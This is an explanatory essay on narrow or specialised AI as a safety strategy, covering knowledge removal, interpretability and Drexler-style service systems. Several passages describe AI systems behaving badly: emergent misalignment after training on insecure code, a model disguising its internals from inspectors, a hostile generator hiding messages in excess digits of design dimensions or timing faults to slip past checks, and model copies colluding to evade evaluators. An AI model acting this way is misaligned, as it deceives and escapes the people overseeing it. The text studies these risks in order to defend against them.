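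The main advantage is that the labels can be incomplete. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and routed a single word, "California", to one position in the network's internal state. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also strongly associated with that position, although the researchers had not routed them. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that the routed examples create useful features in the chosen part, and that these features also help the network predict related text that isn't labelled, which leaves less error for the other parts to learn from.

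They tested this by trying to remove the topic of trees and forests from a model trained on children's stories. When they labelled only some of the stories on this topic, routing removed it more thoroughly than deleting the labelled stories from the training data. When they labelled all of them, deletion was the most durable method. Routing also made the model worse at other stories.

Cloud and colleagues got weaker results when they routed 20 words connected with virology in a larger model, with 700 million parameters. Deleting the chosen part at first damaged the model's predictions of general text slightly more than those of biology text. A short period of ordinary training repaired most of this. After an attempt to restore the biology with two documents, the loss (the error in predicting text) was still 0.18 higher than before deletion on biology text, but only 0.03 higher on general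 text. The knowledge was at least partly separate, though not as cleanly as intended.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Examples that are clearly about biology update only the removable part. The model processes some clearly unrelated examples with that part switched off, which teaches it to manage without. Everything else trains the whole network as usual. Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text each model needed before it matched an ordinary model's performance on biology:

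| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |
| Improved gradient routing | 92 million |

So routing matched the stricter filter without discarding the neighbouring subjects, although it slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models. All of these models are tiny, so the trend may not continue at larger sizes.

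The newest version supports several removable subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The output of a layer is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σᵢ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ)

where *h*ᵢₙ is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the main module, the other *E*ᵢ are the subject modules, and each *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The main module is always on. A text about virology always trains the virology module, but it trains the shared part of the network only some of the time. Developers can set how often. More shared training makes the model better at virology when the module is on, and less ignorant when it is off.

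Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60 per cent of the way through its training, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be 1 for permitted subjects and 0 for forbidden ones. In a test on children's stories with four removable topics, the ratio was 0.99 for a permitted topic and 0.61 for a forbidden one. A model that had never seen the forbidden topic scored 0.65 on it. A ratio of 0 is therefore unrealistic when subjects overlap, because a model can learn much of what it needs for one kind of story from the others.

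Roland and colleagues also trained models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One training run produced a model whose modules people could switch on in any combination, and it came close to matching separate models trained on filtered data. Training five filtered models separately would have cost five times as much. In tests from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models fell further behind an unrestricted model on the removed subjects, while the gap on the retained subjects stayed small. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested resistance to relearning with only about half a million tokens, and they expect that more would recover part of the knowledge.

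In all these methods, people run the training and have to name each subject in advance. Switching off three modules and leaving virology on does not create a virology specialist in Drexler's sense, because the main module has learned from general web text and still contains knowledge about people, money and politics.

### Cutting a narrow network out of a broad one

If broad training is necessary, people could train a general network and then remove everything outside one field. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons (the small units that make up a network). Michaud and colleagues looked for such a division in networks trained on two families of their bit-counting tasks. They removed each neuron in turn, measured how much this affected performance on the family they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that mattered least.

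The two families often shared neurons. When Michaud and colleagues deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little further training could often revive some of the unwanted one. The skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, even when the networks differed only in their random starting values. An extra training stage largely solved the problem in this setting. In that stage, the network was trained only on the wanted tasks, with a penalty on every neuron still in use. This concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons and permanently erased the other skill.

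Language models were harder to specialise. Michaud and colleagues cut down a Llama model with about a billion parameters to specialise in Python code. After some further training, choosing neurons by their importance to Python worked no better than choosing them at random. They found no separate group of Python neurons, at least by their measure. Skills in a large network seem to be spread across many neurons that each contribute to many skills.

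Cutting down an existing model was still an efficient way to get a small one. For a given size and amount of training data, the cut-down model predicted Python better than a network trained from scratch or one distilled from a larger model. But Michaud and colleagues did not measure what the smaller model could do outside Python. A small model takes less compute to run and can store less knowledge, but its size alone does not ensure that it lacks knowledge of any particular subject.

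### Narrow training can change conduct broadly

Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on others. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did.

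The same insecure answers did not have this effect when the requests in the training data explained that the code was for a class on computer security. In another version of the experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a certain trigger was present, and the trained model gave misaligned answers only when it saw that trigger.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later tried to keep such a change narrow by training models to give bad advice about medicine but not about other subjects. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data was not enough. They succeeded by penalising a model more the further its answers on other subjects moved from the original model's. Without the penalty, training tended to make the models harmful on other subjects too, apparently because a general shift towards harmful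 conduct fits the data more efficiently than a special rule for medicine.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used another method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in which they identified directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to unwanted concepts and blocked them during training. This cut the misaligned answers caused by training on insecure code roughly tenfold. Inoculation prompting can also help, probably for the same reason that the security class did.

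The penalty requires a sound original model for comparison, and the other two methods require a description of the unwanted concept or behaviour. An auditor who checks only that a curriculum stays on its subject could miss the problem, because the insecure code was entirely about programming. A nearly empty learner of the kind Drexler described might be less affected, because it would not have learned a wide range of human characters, but nobody has built one to test this.

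### Can strong ability be narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that specialists could be both safe and useful enough to matter. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that hard tasks need general mental machinery. Their main example is a proposal to use an AI system only to persuade politicians to ban dangerous AI. Superhuman persuasion requires predicting how people will react to many possible messages and steering them towards one unlikely outcome. A system that can do this can think any thought that a person can. Developers train such a system without designing its inner workings, so they cannot restrict the machinery to one purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on such a restriction to training an AI to drive red cars and relying on it to be unable to drive blue ones.

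They apply a different argument to systems that only write mathematical proofs. They accept that an automatic checker could make the output reliable, but ask which theorem would stop the next developer from building a dangerous AI. "This system is safe to use" is not a mathematical statement, and anyone who could turn it into one would already understand intelligence well enough to build a safe system directly. They suspect that people who propose such systems imagine a narrow system when judging its safety and a general one when judging its usefulness.

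Superhuman narrow systems do exist. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of components, a problem biologists had worked on for decades, and it learned mainly from known sequences and structures. Neither system can hold a conversation or form a plan about the outside world. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the chess example by arguing that computers had little effect on the economy when they overtook people at chess in the 1990s, whereas ChatGPT's generality made people expect large economic changes. This argument applies less well to AlphaFold, whose predictions have become a standard tool in biology. But AlphaFold does not meet the standard Yudkowsky and Soares set, which is to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI.

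In chess and protein structure, the input and output have a fixed form, and there is either an exact way to score an answer or a large collection of correct ones. Many other tasks lack these features, including research on AI safety. Michaud and colleagues trace the disagreement to an open question about how general systems work. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, people should in principle be able to transfer the few they need into a competent specialist. If its ability comes mostly from one unified method of reasoning, a specialist as strong as the general model would have to contain that method too.

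The experiments on removing knowledge fit a mixture of the two. Facts about virology are separable enough that a filter or a removable module can keep most of them out. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still read an unfamiliar biology text and answer questions about it, so whatever they used to understand new material had survived, roughly as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict.

Drexler's example, engineering design, lies between protein structure and persuasion. People can use physics to score a design for an aircraft wing, but finding a good design involves choosing means to an end, and he acknowledges that this kind of reasoning extends without a clear break from circuit design to strategic planning. A model that is superhuman at engineering might therefore have much of the reasoning ability that a strategist needs. It would lack information about the world, and people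 would have to keep that information out of every task they gave it.

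## Reading knowledge out of a model

People who want to use a model's knowledge without relying on its outputs could try to read that knowledge from the model's internals and apply it themselves. Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied how neural networks work, compared this to using a microscope. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, calls the idea "microscope AI". Developers train a model to predict some body of data, researchers study what it has learned, and people base their decisions on those findings rather than on the model's outputs.

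Olah's example is Google Translate, which people normally use to translate sentences. A microscope would instead let them see what the system learned about language in training, which might include patterns that no linguist has noticed.

A hostile oracle can choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A model has less opportunity to do this when researchers examine its network directly, because they decide where to look. However, the trusted base then has to include the tools that read the network and the judgement of the people who interpret the output.

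### What microscope AI assumes

The proposal assumes that the model only predicts. During training, researchers would use their tools to check that the model was not searching for ways to achieve a goal, and would stop if they found signs that it was. But it may be impossible to separate prediction cleanly from this kind of search. To predict a strong chess player's next move, for instance, a model may have to search for good moves itself. If a model developed a goal before the tools could detect it, it might also learn to disguise its workings. The method is therefore much safer for a predictor that people have trained and monitored themselves than for a finished network from an untrusted system, which could have arranged the parameters to mislead them.

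It also assumes that people can read the network. Olah hoped for something like decompiling a program, which recovers readable code from machine code. He accepted that the result might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines of code, but thought it could still be faithful and understandable. He had noticed that stronger image-recognition networks sometimes had clearer internal concepts than weaker ones. He guessed that this trend would continue up to about human ability, and that beyond this point the concepts would still be clear but increasingly alien to people.

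Even if both assumptions hold, a person still has to understand the knowledge and act on it. That is feasible for a few important decisions but far too slow for controlling a robot's hand. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act on their own, and was more hopeful about other uses of the same tools, such as auditing models before release.

### New chess ideas from AlphaZero

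AlphaZero is a good test case because it reached superhuman play without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

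For each position, the network's internal activity is a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, *v*, for those numbers. Before AlphaZero moves, it compares many possible continuations. The researchers took one it preferred and others it rejected, and looked for weights that scored the preferred line at least as highly at every step *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

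Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activity on a rejected one. Suppose the activity at each step is a pair of numbers, (3, 1) then (4, 2) on the preferred line and (2, 1) then (2, 3) on the rejected one. The weights (1, 0) give scores of 3 and 4 on the preferred line against 2 and 2 on the rejected one, so they qualify. The weights (0, 1) give 1 and 2 against 1 and 3, so they fail at the second step. The first number may therefore measure something that the preferred plan is meant to increase. Schut and colleagues also favoured solutions with mostly zero weights, to keep each concept simple.

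This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two stages. They first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in the relevant positions on some examples of each concept, then tested whether it had learned the concept using examples it had not seen. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Next, they kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from games between human grandmasters. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

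Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then took part in a study. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same three or four concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

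Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before studying and 47 per cent afterwards. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king so much that White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position, whereas without the advance the sacrifice would have lost. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but the grandmasters were surprised by how AlphaZero combined such ideas.

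The study counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so it shows that top players came to choose AlphaZero's moves more often. It did not measure whether they won more games. It also had no comparison group that studied other positions, so the players may only have learned to look for less natural moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They had trouble putting the concepts into words and taught them only through examples.

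### Turning a network into code

People can check a program more easily than a list of weights. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the conversion of small networks into Python, a first step towards the verified code that Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped to obtain from neural networks. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers, called the hidden state, as a memory between items. Their method, MIPS, works as follows:

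1. It searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly on the test examples.
2. It rewrites the network's parameters in a simpler form that gives the same outputs, and rounds those that are very close to whole numbers.
3. It records the hidden states that occur and looks for a pattern, such as a few tight clusters or a regular grid, that lets it replace them with bits or whole numbers.
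4. It makes a table of how each state and input lead to the next state and output, finds a short formula that fits the table, and writes the formula as Python code.

The network that learned to add binary numbers had hidden states in four clusters, which corresponded to two bits, the latest digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS used these bits to write a short program that adds each pair of digits and carries a 1 when necessary. Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, not just those in the tests, though they had to set up this proof by hand.

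MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52 per cent. The researchers had already excluded tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly, and including them would have lowered the share. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison is weak evidence about newer language models, although MIPS has the separate advantage of not depending on code that people have already written.

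MIPS failed for two main reasons. In some networks, the hidden states nearly formed a regular grid but were too noisy or distorted for MIPS to read every point correctly, and a few wrong entries in the table were enough to prevent it from finding a formula. Other networks, such as those for finding the most common number in a list, stored information in continuously varying quantities, which MIPS could not convert into bits or whole numbers.

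Code is not always readable either. One network learned to add the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification step, MIPS turned it into a program full of unexplained constants, such as 198 and 483. With simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Even when people cannot replace a network with a program, they may be able to prove something about the network itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models). Each transformer read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest.

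The most direct way to prove a transformer's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but the work grows so quickly with input length that it soon becomes impossible. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by working out how the transformers found the answer. A transformer assigns each number a share of its attention, which determines how much that number affects the output. In these transformers, a number received about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, and the output was mostly a copy of the number that received the most attention.

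This explanation allows a proof to examine the parts of a transformer separately, and to cover many inputs at once. The parts that the explanation leaves out still affect the output, and the proof has to assume that they do so in the most harmful way possible. A shorter proof examines less of the detail, so it has to make more of these pessimistic assumptions and can usually guarantee less. The averages for four of the 102 types of proof that Gross and colleagues tried show the trade-off:

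| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Examine the main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs take about the same amount of work, but one guarantees twice the accuracy of the other. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a better guarantee for a proof of a given length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) observes that this makes such proofs a useful test of explanations. A false account of a network may convince a researcher, but it will not lead to a short proof with a strong guarantee.

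The pessimistic assumptions become a serious problem in larger networks. Suppose 100 parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 1 or −1. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically about 10. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 100. Errors that pass through several layers can grow even faster, until the proof guarantees almost nothing. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle.

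Later researchers have proved useful bounds for networks that learned modular addition (adding as on a clock face) and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main difficulty in going further is that people have written these proofs by hand. The paper proposes basing the proofs on a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity as a combination of simpler features. A procedure that turned one crosscoder into a proof could be applied to any network that has a crosscoder.

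An accuracy guarantee, like a run of passed tests, does not rule out hidden behaviour. A transformer that is exactly 99.92 per cent accurate still gets about 13,000 of the 17 million inputs wrong, whereas the proof for the binary adder covers every input.

### How much of a model people can explain

Researchers have converted networks into code, or proved things about them, only for tasks that a programmer could code in a few lines. Nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model, which has billions of parameters. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) argues that nobody ever will. If readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s from rules supplied by human experts. Expert systems are much weaker than language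 models, so Cheng concludes that the valuable part of a language model must be the part that such rules can't describe.

The comparison with the 1980s is the weak step in Cheng's argument. As Barstad said in reply to a similar objection, people wrote those rules by hand, and a set from another source, in this case a network, could be far larger. The failure of expert systems therefore does not show that no readable description exists. Cheng's stronger argument cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. A short and exact description is possible when the behaviour itself is simple, as in binary addition, but skilled translation or medical diagnosis may have no such description.

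Partial explanations are still useful, and Cheng agrees that they can reveal dangerous blind spots. But they are least reliable for rare behaviour. Suppose the program that multiplies wrongly only for 237 were a neural network. Researchers could describe it as a multiplier, support that description with many examples of its internal activity, and be right about 999 inputs in 1,000.

A plausible explanation can also be wrong about common behaviour. Schut and colleagues note that methods like theirs can give inconsistent results with different sets of examples, and that it is hard to show that a concept causes a model's decisions. Training a model to look understandable to developers' tools may make matters worse. Olah and his co-authors warned that such training could produce a model that misleads the people inspecting it. The tools might find tidy concepts in the parts they examine, while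 the computation that determines the model's output happens elsewhere.

### Testing the knowledge instead of the reading

Researchers do not have to rely on their reading of a model if they can test what they found without the model. If a network seems to have learned that a certain group of molecules kills bacteria, they can put those molecules in a dish with bacteria. The result depends on the chemistry, not on whether they understood the network correctly or whether the network was honest.

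Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues searched for new antibiotics in this way, in a study published in *Nature* at the end of 2023. They tested 39,312 compounds against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections, and trained neural networks on the results. The networks then predicted the activity of about 12 million other compounds. For the promising ones, another program identified the part of the molecule responsible for the high prediction. The researchers used these parts to group the compounds into possible new classes of antibiotic, and tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those in the proposed classes were more likely to work. Compounds from one class also reduced infections with drug-resistant *S. aureus* in mice.

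These experiments confirmed that the compounds kill bacteria and that the proposed classes were useful for finding them, but not that the explanation of the networks was complete or that the networks' other predictions were right. The tests were independent of the networks but not of the researchers, because the same team ran the search and the experiments.

A proof can serve the same purpose in mathematics and programming. Once Michaud and colleagues had proved their adder correct, they no longer needed to understand the original network or even keep it. In chess, the natural test of a new idea would be to have players or engines use it in many games and see whether their results improve.

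A claim picked from many needs a fresh test, as does a program picked from many candidates. If researchers extract 100 false claims from a model and test each at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about five will appear to be true. The model's producer may also have influenced which true claims are easiest to find, and a true claim can still be dangerous to act on. Some claims cannot be tested safely. For example, a model might contain an accurate theory of how a new virus would spread, but researchers could not safely test it by releasing the virus.

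## Dividing large tasks and combining specialists

People can check a single claim, proof or short program, but they often want something larger from a very capable AI system. Designing a bridge, for example, involves finding out what its users need, inventing structures, calculating whether they will hold, and explaining the result. If one untrusted system did all of this, it would need broad knowledge, and its output would be large and hard to check. People can instead divide the work among specialists, each of which receives only the information it needs and returns its result in a fixed format. Each result has to pass a separate check.

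### Drexler's engineering system

Drexler's 2015 paper ends with an outline of such a system for engineering design. Suppose a village uses it to design a footbridge. The parts might work as follows:

| Part | Receives | Returns | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch interface | the villagers' words and drawings | labelled diagrams and a table of requirements | the catalogue of past designs |
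| Specification generator | the diagrams and the table | a formal description of the span, loads, materials and cost limit | the conversation |
| Design generators | the specification and similar past designs | candidate bridges | who wants the bridge, and where |
| Simulator | one bridge and a set of loads | stresses and movements | the requirements |
| Design evaluators | the specification, a candidate and the simulator's results | scores | which generator produced the candidate |
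| Curator | new designs that scored well | entries in the catalogue | the villagers' requests |

Another part, the explainer, reverses the specification generator's work by turning formal descriptions back into words and diagrams. It also reports requirements that are ambiguous or conflict. For example, if the villagers ask for a bridge that two people can carry and a tractor can cross, the explainer reports that they have to choose between the two.

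The fixed formats let people check each part separately. The villagers can measure the stream to confirm the span, and read the explainer's version to see which loads the bridge should carry. These checks would miss a mistake that the specification generator and the explainer share, so somebody should also read the formal figures. People can test the simulator on cases with known answers. For example, doubling the length of a simple beam while keeping the load per metre the same should make it sag 16 times as far. They can test the evaluators by adding designs with known faults to the candidates.

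Because Drexler's specialists restart before every task, the catalogue is the system's main memory. A generator could also use it to pass messages to later projects. Suppose a design has 50 dimensions, and the generator specifies each dimension to four more decimal places than any workshop can use. The extra digits could carry about 660 bits, or roughly 80 characters of text. A simple program can remove them by rounding every dimension, and the evaluators can then score the rounded design.

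People also have to check how the task was divided. Suppose the bridge may weigh at most 1,000 kilograms, and the plan allows 400 for the deck, 400 for the beams and 300 for the railings. Every component can meet its limit while the bridge weighs 1,100 kilograms. Adding up the limits reveals this mistake, but a missing requirement, such as strength in a flood, is harder to notice because every part passes all its checks. Drexler has another specialist divide the tasks. If that specialist is untrusted, people need to confirm that components meeting their separate specifications will together meet the original one.

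The parts must also interpret their shared formats the same way. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in imperial units and another read the figures as metric.

### AI as a collection of services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended this idea to AI as a whole. He described superintelligence as a collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a book or proposing a circuit. Some of the services develop new services, so he argued that the collection could become as capable as a general agent without any single part having to be one. Earlier writers had often imagined superintelligence as a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

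In this account, services design and test replacements for other services rather than improving themselves, and people can monitor that work from outside. Drexler pointed out that a general agent able to design bridges would still have to interpret requests, generate designs and evaluate them. Putting these functions inside one opaque system would hide them from inspection without making the task simpler.

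The 2019 report also relies less on keeping systems ignorant. A translation system benefits from knowing about sport, history and human motives, but its task is still only to turn one text into another. Drexler concluded that people can sometimes limit a system's task without limiting its knowledge. People can keep the footbridge system's design generators ignorant of the village as a safeguard, but its interface may have to know a good deal about people to understand the villagers, so they need the option of limiting its task instead.

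Drexler expected development to favour parts that do nothing outside their tasks, because extra activity wastes computing power. This is reasonable for activity that uses a lot of computation, but the pressure to avoid waste would do little to prevent sabotage, because a generator could weaken one bridge design in a thousand with almost no extra computation.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a project has 100 steps, each correct 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the project succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

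Checking every step makes the whole project much more likely to succeed. Suppose a check accepts all sound work and catches 95 per cent of faults, and people have each step redone until it passes. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 9,900 are sound, 95 are faulty and fail, and 5 are faulty but pass. So only 5 in 9,905 accepted steps are faulty, and the whole project succeeds about 95 per cent of the time.

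The result is very different if the producer always gets the same step wrong and the other 99 right. Its average accuracy is still 99 per cent, but redoing the faulty step never produces a correct version. Each wrong attempt has a 5 per cent chance of passing the check, so after 14 attempts the check is more likely than not to have accepted one. The project can succeed only if a different producer does that step.

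Faults that occur together can also do less damage than independent ones. Suppose a misunderstanding ruins all 100 steps in one project out of 100, and every other project is faultless. The average accuracy per step is again 99 per cent, but 99 per cent of projects succeed, even without a check. The average accuracy per step is therefore not enough to predict how often whole projects will succeed.

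A hostile producer can choose the pattern that does the most harm. If it can predict which faults the check will miss, it can use one and succeed at the first attempt. Otherwise, it can submit a new fault at the same step after each rejection, and it would succeed within five attempts about 23 per cent of the time.

People can respond by limiting the number of attempts. In this example, an honest producer has about one step rejected per project, so a single rejection is weak evidence about its intentions. But it would have the same step rejected twice in a row in fewer than one project in 100, so a second rejection is a good reason to investigate or to give the step to somebody else.

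### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used division and repeated attempts on a very long task, the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Leading models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks when they had to produce the whole solution themselves, but failed with more.

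Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for one move at a time. Each call supplied the rules, a method, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The method was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and, on the turns in between, to make the only legal move that didn't involve that disk. The model had to return its move and the new position in an exact format. The next call included that move and position but none of the earlier history or reasoning.

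For each step, the researchers collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to a single rival answer. The right answer then gains a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

The short answers in the experiment were wrong roughly once in 1,000 times. At exactly that rate, with independent errors, the formula gives these chances of completing the whole puzzle:

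| Lead required | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The required lead grows slowly as tasks get longer or models get worse. Even if one vote in ten were wrong, a lead of eight would give at least a 95 per cent chance of completing all the steps.

Voting is practical only if each piece of work is small. If a model makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time and has to supply 1,000 moves in one answer, only about one answer in 23,000 will be entirely correct. People would have to collect an enormous number of answers before several correct ones agreed.

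Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format, instead of trying to repair it. Long answers were often a sign of confusion, and the error rate rose to about 10 per cent when an answer passed 700 tokens.

The system completed the puzzle without a mistake. Each step needed at least three votes, so the system made more than three million calls to the model. To keep the cost down, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory led the work, reported that small models like this gave the best reliability for the money. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the choice saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. They acknowledged that a short, ordinary program could solve the puzzle almost for free, but they wanted to test whether language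 models could carry out a long task reliably.

The model's mistakes were not entirely independent. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs never failed on the same step. But in the full experiment, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced this excess. One step took 18 votes to settle. In two published wrong answers for that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, mistook the bottom disk for the top one and chose the same illegal move.

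A few lines of code that enforced the rules would have rejected this move however many votes it received. Such a check matters more if the model is hostile, because copies of it could all vote for the same bad move. People can avoid relying on the votes by having a simple program replay all the moves and confirm that each is legal and that the stack reaches the right peg.

### Less regular work

The Tower of Hanoi is a favourable case for several reasons:

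- The researchers supplied a method that was known to work.
- A short description of the current position and the previous move contains everything needed to choose the next move.
- Every step has exactly one right answer, so a program can count identical votes.
- The steps are about equally difficult, and the researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate on a sample before starting.

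Designing a footbridge has almost none of these advantages. Ten good designers might propose ten different bridges, so counting identical designs would not identify the best one. Someone also has to decide how to divide the work. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish this kind of insight from execution, which means carrying out a method someone else supplied. Their main experiment tested only execution.

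If small models can execute most of a task's steps, people may be able to give those steps to models that are weak enough to trust, and ask the untrusted system only for a method. People would have to check the method, but they would not depend on the untrusted system to carry it out.

In a smaller experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had the model decide how to divide the work. In some calls, the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers. In others, it voted on the proposals or solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. The model had more to decide than in the puzzle, but each problem still had a single answer that could be checked with a calculator.

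*LEAD* (2026) tested the one-step method on the Tower of Hanoi and on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of *n* pieces swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. The tests required both the move and the resulting position, so that a bad choice could be distinguished from a mistake in carrying it out. However, the researchers again supplied the best strategy, so the puzzles do not show how well this kind of division would work for engineering or scientific research, where people may not know the method in advance and several answers may be acceptable.

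### Safe parts in a dangerous whole

Drexler himself warned that people could build a dangerous system out of safe parts. In his 2015 paper, he wrote that combined specialists could have abilities that nothing effectively limits. In 2019 he added that connected services might start to behave like an agent even if no one designed them to, and that no sharp line separates agents from other systems.

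This could happen in the footbridge system after a small change. Drexler's curator stores designs that are new and perform well. Suppose it instead stored the designs that users accepted most quickly, and the generators based new designs on them. Over many projects, the catalogue would fill with bridges that impress people at first sight. The system would become better at persuasion even if none of its parts had that aim. Restarting the parts would not help, because the change would be in the catalogue.

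A generator that does not know what its designs are for has less information it could use to plan against people, but it also cannot recognise a harmful project. A malicious user could request a tank, a valve and a heater separately and combine them into equipment for making a weapon. To prevent this, somebody has to see all the requests together and understand what they could produce. An AI system given that job would need much of the broad knowledge that dividing the task was meant to withhold.

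In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler proposes that people make the main decisions. AI systems compete to propose plans and criticise one another's proposals, and people choose a plan with advice from other AI systems. Specialised agents then carry it out in small stages, within a budget and a schedule, while separate systems monitor them and report to people. No single system therefore does all of the proposing, approving, carrying out and judging of a plan.

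This would work well for the footbridge, because engineers can examine the chosen design and load the finished bridge with sandbags before anyone crosses it. It would be less reliable for a plan to reorganise a country's hospitals. People could decide which plan to adopt, but they would depend on AI advisers to predict each plan's effects, so bad advice could lead them to choose a bad plan.

### Whether the parts could collude

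If the generators and evaluators had a common hidden aim, a generator could weaken a bridge and the evaluators could leave the fault out of their reports. Drexler thinks people can readily prevent this kind of collusion. He listed five conditions that should make it harder in 2019, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* added a sixth, limited communication. Most of them are doubtful if the systems are copies of one model or close relatives:

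| Collusion should be harder if... | Possible problem with related models |
|---|---|
| it needs many participants | copies may all make the same choice |
| one refusal is enough to defeat it | there may be no system inclined to refuse |
| the systems have different histories and opposing aims | their history is shared, and different instructions may not change a hidden aim |
| the systems can communicate only through a few channels | copies may coordinate without messages, because each can expect the others to act as it does |
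| each system makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do | copies may not need to observe one another or build up trust |
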